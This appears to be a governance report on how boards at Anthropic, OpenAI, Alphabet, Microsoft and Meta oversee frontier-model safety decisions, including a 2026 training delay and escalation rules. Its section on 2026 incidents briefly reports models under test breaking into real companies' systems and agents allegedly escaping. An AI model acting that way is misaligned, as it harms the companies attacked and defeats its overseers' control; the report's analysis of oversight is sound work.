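Under earlier versions of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose such a change, and the board had to approve it after consulting the trust. If Anthropic followed this rule, its directors did make a decision about catastrophic risk, and they chose to loosen the company's commitment. The published policy does not record how each director voted or what the trustees advised, so it does not show whether anyone resisted.

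A board that hears the evidence, discusses it and accepts more risk has completed the fourth step, even if critics dislike the result, so the change was not a failure of the process. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on who could make Anthropic wait before its next training run, makes a better criticism when it calls the company's scaling policy "the mast it untied", after the mast to which Ulysses had his sailors tie him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A company adopts such a promise because it expects to be tempted to break it later, so the promise is only a statement of intent if the same people can cancel it when that happens.

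### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He said no particular incident had led to the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment.

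*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) both attribute the decision to Amodei and the company. Neither mentions a vote by the board or the trust. The scaling policy would not require one, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can choose to wait. It makes sense to require fewer approvals for caution than for taking a risk, but this means the delay is not evidence of what the board would do if Amodei wanted to go ahead and others did not.

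Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The directors could make this promise firmer by defining "satisfied" in advance. They might require that an outside team try and fail to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Otherwise, the executives who want to start training will also judge whether Anthropic has made enough progress.

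The delay did little to test the priorities of the company or its board, because investors did not punish it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, as Ortutay reported. Judging by the valuation at the share sale, that added roughly $260 billion to the company's value. The announcement may not have been the only cause, since Nolan noted that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend. Anthropic and OpenAI partly confirmed the rumours on 5 December. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted by ABC News, expects "the real test" to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

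The delay also has a smaller effect than its length suggests. Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that smaller-scale research would continue and let Anthropic make up some, "but far from all", of the lost time, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect.

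Amodei announced a second measure, an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimated that if the company kept this up while AI took over more and more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A director who compared the first measure's "six weeks" with the second's "14 days" would probably rank the two in the wrong order. This is a good reason for a board to ask for an estimate of what a safety measure achieves, as well as a description of it.

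Directors also have more to catch up on between meetings. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, estimated that the company is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, Ortutay reported.

### Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Microsoft and Meta, the three largest technology companies that build frontier models, have no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. Each has published a framework for severe AI risks, and the February 2025 versions left release decisions to managers. Google's framework assigned these decisions to internal bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates made the final decision after reading an assessment of the model and its safeguards. At Meta, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more tests or require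 more safeguards. Meta also promised to stop developing a model if it rated the model's risk critical and could not reduce it.

The boards' committees have broad duties that could include decisions about conflicts between safety and business, but do not specifically mention them. Alphabet's full board and three of its committees share oversight of AI, and the company resisted a proposal to add AI to its audit committee's charter. Microsoft's environmental, social and public policy committee covers responsible AI along with climate, human rights and lobbying. Meta's audit and risk oversight committee reviews the company's main risks with management.

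| Developer | Who makes the first decision on a release | Special role for the board or another body | Who can replace the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designated person | The foundation's safety committee can halt a release | The foundation |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust must approve in one defined case | The trust, for four of seven; founders have 50.1% of votes for the rest |
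| Alphabet | Internal safety councils | None in the framework | Founders, with 52.9% of votes |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or delegates | None in the framework | Shareholders generally |
| Meta | A leadership team | None in the framework | Mark Zuckerberg, with 60.8% of votes |

A blank in the third column means that the company's framework doesn't require managers to bring the matter to the board. The board can still order managers to hold back a product, as any board can, but its directors may first hear of a close decision after customers are using the model.

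The last column may matter more in a real dispute. Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive as well as its controlling shareholder, so directors who blocked a model he wanted to release could lose their seats at the next annual meeting. At Alphabet, the founders could do the same if they voted together. Anthropic's founders have a similar share of the general votes but cannot remove the directors whom the trust elects. This is the most important protection in Anthropic's structure, and it would help most if the board and the chief executive were openly opposed, as they were at OpenAI in 2023. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its directors have more to fear from investors who want growth than from any one person.

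Structure alone is a poor guide to what a company will do. OpenAI's old board had nearly complete legal independence, but it failed in its 2023 attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. A Meta board that Mark Zuckerberg respected might get its way by asking. An independent structure can still let directors press an objection after the chief executive has refused to listen.

### When directors heard of the 2026 incidents

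In 2026, models under test broke into real companies' systems. Such an incident is a simple test of how a developer escalates risks to its board. An outsider could learn most of what they need from four dates: when the model broke in, when staff noticed, when the chief executive heard and when the directors heard. They would also need to know what, if anything, the directors decided in response.

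Public accounts cover the incidents themselves much better than when directors learned of them. Anthropic told investors what its models had done and that it had found no sign of hidden goals. The nonprofits suing five developers allege that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had escaped. These accounts cover the models, the victims and the companies' staff, but do not establish when either company's directors were told. Directors may have heard within hours or only at the next scheduled meeting.

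California law does not ensure that a company's board learns of an incident promptly. The 15-day deadline applies to telling the state, and the quarterly summaries for directors could omit an incident that no employee had reported through the anonymous channel. A company that did only the legal minimum could therefore inform a state agency weeks before it informed its board.

The dates matter because directors who hear about a break-in on the first day can still ask whether to suspend similar tests, warn other companies or postpone a release that relies on the same safeguards. Two months later, managers have already made those decisions, and the board can review a report on them. A well-run company might have good reasons to wait a day or two before telling directors, since early accounts of a break-in are often wrong, but not to wait for the next quarterly meeting.

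To make incidents and pauses easier to handle, Sharma proposes that the board specify in advance who can pause a release, what evidence triggers a pause, what must change before work resumes and who can override the pause. Anyone who overrode a pause would have to record the reasons before the release. Managers who bypassed a safeguard would have to report it promptly to the responsible committee and would face set consequences.

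He would also have the finance chief calculate, before each launch, what a 90-day delay would cost, including computing bills that continue during the delay, promises to customers, and the effect on executives' pay. Suppose a developer has reserved $3 billion of computing power for a launch quarter and tied a third of its executives' bonuses to that quarter's sales. A director who learns this in advance can keep cash in reserve and change the bonus plan. If the safety team asks for more time in the last week before the launch, it is too late to do either, and the executives deciding whether to agree will lose money if they do.
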